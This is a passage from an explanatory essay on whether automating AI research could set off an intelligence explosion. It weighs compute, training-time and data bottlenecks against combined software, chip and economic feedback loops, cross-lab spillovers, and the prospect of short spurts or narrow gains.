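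That depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 using changes in the relative prices of researchers and computation. Their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. Chan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs. If researchers can learn something useful only from experiments that are, say, a hundredth the size of those runs, then experiments must grow as the runs do, and Whitfill and Wu's data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms would not help, since they would reduce the computation needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion. If small experiments remain informative, the need for computation would limit progress much less.

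Each side has some evidence. Researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from very small ones, and AI might improve those predictions. But some of the most valuable algorithms outperform others only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only until its quality matches the amount of training computation. Further improvements then add nothing without more chips. They also suggest a reason to doubt that progress depends so heavily on chips. Perhaps researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because their companies kept buying more chips, and would have found other kinds if chips had run short.

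Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that the debate needs experiments. A company could assign random amounts of staff and computation to its research teams and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues propose varying the amount of AI labour instead, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. No company seems to have published the results of such a test.

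Training time is a separate constraint. A large run can take three months or more, and a company cannot use the new model for research until the run is far enough along. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows why extra research cannot make up for a slow cycle. If each improvement in AI leads to improvements worth twice as much in the next model, its effects can double only once per cycle, so with a three-month cycle they can grow at most 16-fold in a year.

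Companies can avoid part of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, and more efficient training shortens the runs. Ord doubts that such methods can shorten the cycle indefinitely. A fixed model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold would probably soon run out of useful changes. Ord thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while cycles get shorter, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they can shrink no further, and finally level off. A minimum training time would therefore prevent endless acceleration, but progress could still become far faster than it is now.

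Data could run short too. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. Models can learn from their own attempts in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but in biology they may have to wait for laboratory results.

### Several weak loops together

These objections concern software alone. AI can also help to design chips, and its revenue pays for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the loops in one model. In the model, each field of research can make research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them.

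Two fields can pass the threshold together even if neither would alone. Suppose that 1% better software speeds up software research by 0.7% and chip research by 0.4%, and that 1% better chips speed up chip research by 0.6% and software research by 0.4%. On its own, software falls short of a loop strength of 1 by 0.3, and chips fall short by 0.4. The pair accelerates if the product of the cross-links, the effects of each field on the other, is greater than the product of the shortfalls. Here it does, because 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 is greater than 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If both cross-links were 0.3, their product would be 0.09 and both fields would slow down.

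In a simulation based on recent trends, Davidson and colleagues found that fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that the model reaches infinity. Tasks that resist automation do not change this result if AI takes over the rest quickly enough. However, the simulation assumes full automation of software research, which is one of the main points in dispute.

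The economic loop has a clear precedent in chips, whose sales helped pay for further research. Its strength for AI is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that in September 2026 the software loop had about 0.6 of the strength it needed (9% a point divided by 15%). In their model the economic loops add to this figure, so they would have to supply more than 0.4. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but most of their spending is funded by investors, whose expectations can change quickly. The wider economy has contributed little so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

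Reviewing economists' models of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it. Their conclusion gives robots and factories more weight than most discussions of AI research do, and it makes the lunar factory's problem of closure relevant again.

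Loops can also combine across companies. Burtsev shows that if improvements spread quickly enough between laboratories, the group could be above the threshold even though every laboratory is below it. Cornish engineers gained from one another's published results in the same way. So measurements at a single company, such as METR's at Anthropic, could miss an acceleration across the industry, and secrecy between companies might slow such an acceleration.

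### Spurts and narrow gains

AI may pass the threshold and later fall back below it, if it quickly makes all the improvements that suit its abilities and then slows down. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare this to picking apples, where a picker soon strips the branches within reach and then needs to become taller to pick more.

Burtsev expresses the same idea in a mathematical model, where AI's gains amplify one another and speed up progress only while AI's help to research outweighs the rising difficulty of the next step. After that, progress continues but no longer feeds its own acceleration. Suppose the help has a strength of 6 throughout, while the difficulty is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the limit of the current methods, and 10 four fifths of the way there. The ratio of help to difficulty falls from 3 to 1.5 to 0.6. Acceleration ends two thirds of the way to the limit, where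 the ratio reaches 1. Someone who measured the loop only at the start would not see this coming.

A spurt can still be large. Davidson and Houlden guess that a software explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of progress at recent rates into less than one year, but they give only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. New methods could also start another spurt. Particle accelerators improved exponentially for decades because physicists replaced each technique as it reached its limit. To do the same without help, AI would have to invent new techniques as well as refine old ones, and taste matters most for inventing them.

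The gains may also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop needs AI to improve only at AI research. Such an AI could become vastly better at programming, mathematics and optimizing algorithms while improving slowly at work whose results are hard to check. This would be hard to notice with some measures of ability. Ord explains that METR's time horizon could in principle rise to infinity, which would mean only that a model never fails at the kinds of tasks in the test. The model might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

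Narrow progress could outpace broad progress for a long time, as computing power outpaced office workers' productivity. But a narrow AI researcher trying to raise a benchmark score might discover how to make models learn from a few examples or keep learning while in use. Cunningham and colleagues think such a discovery could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.
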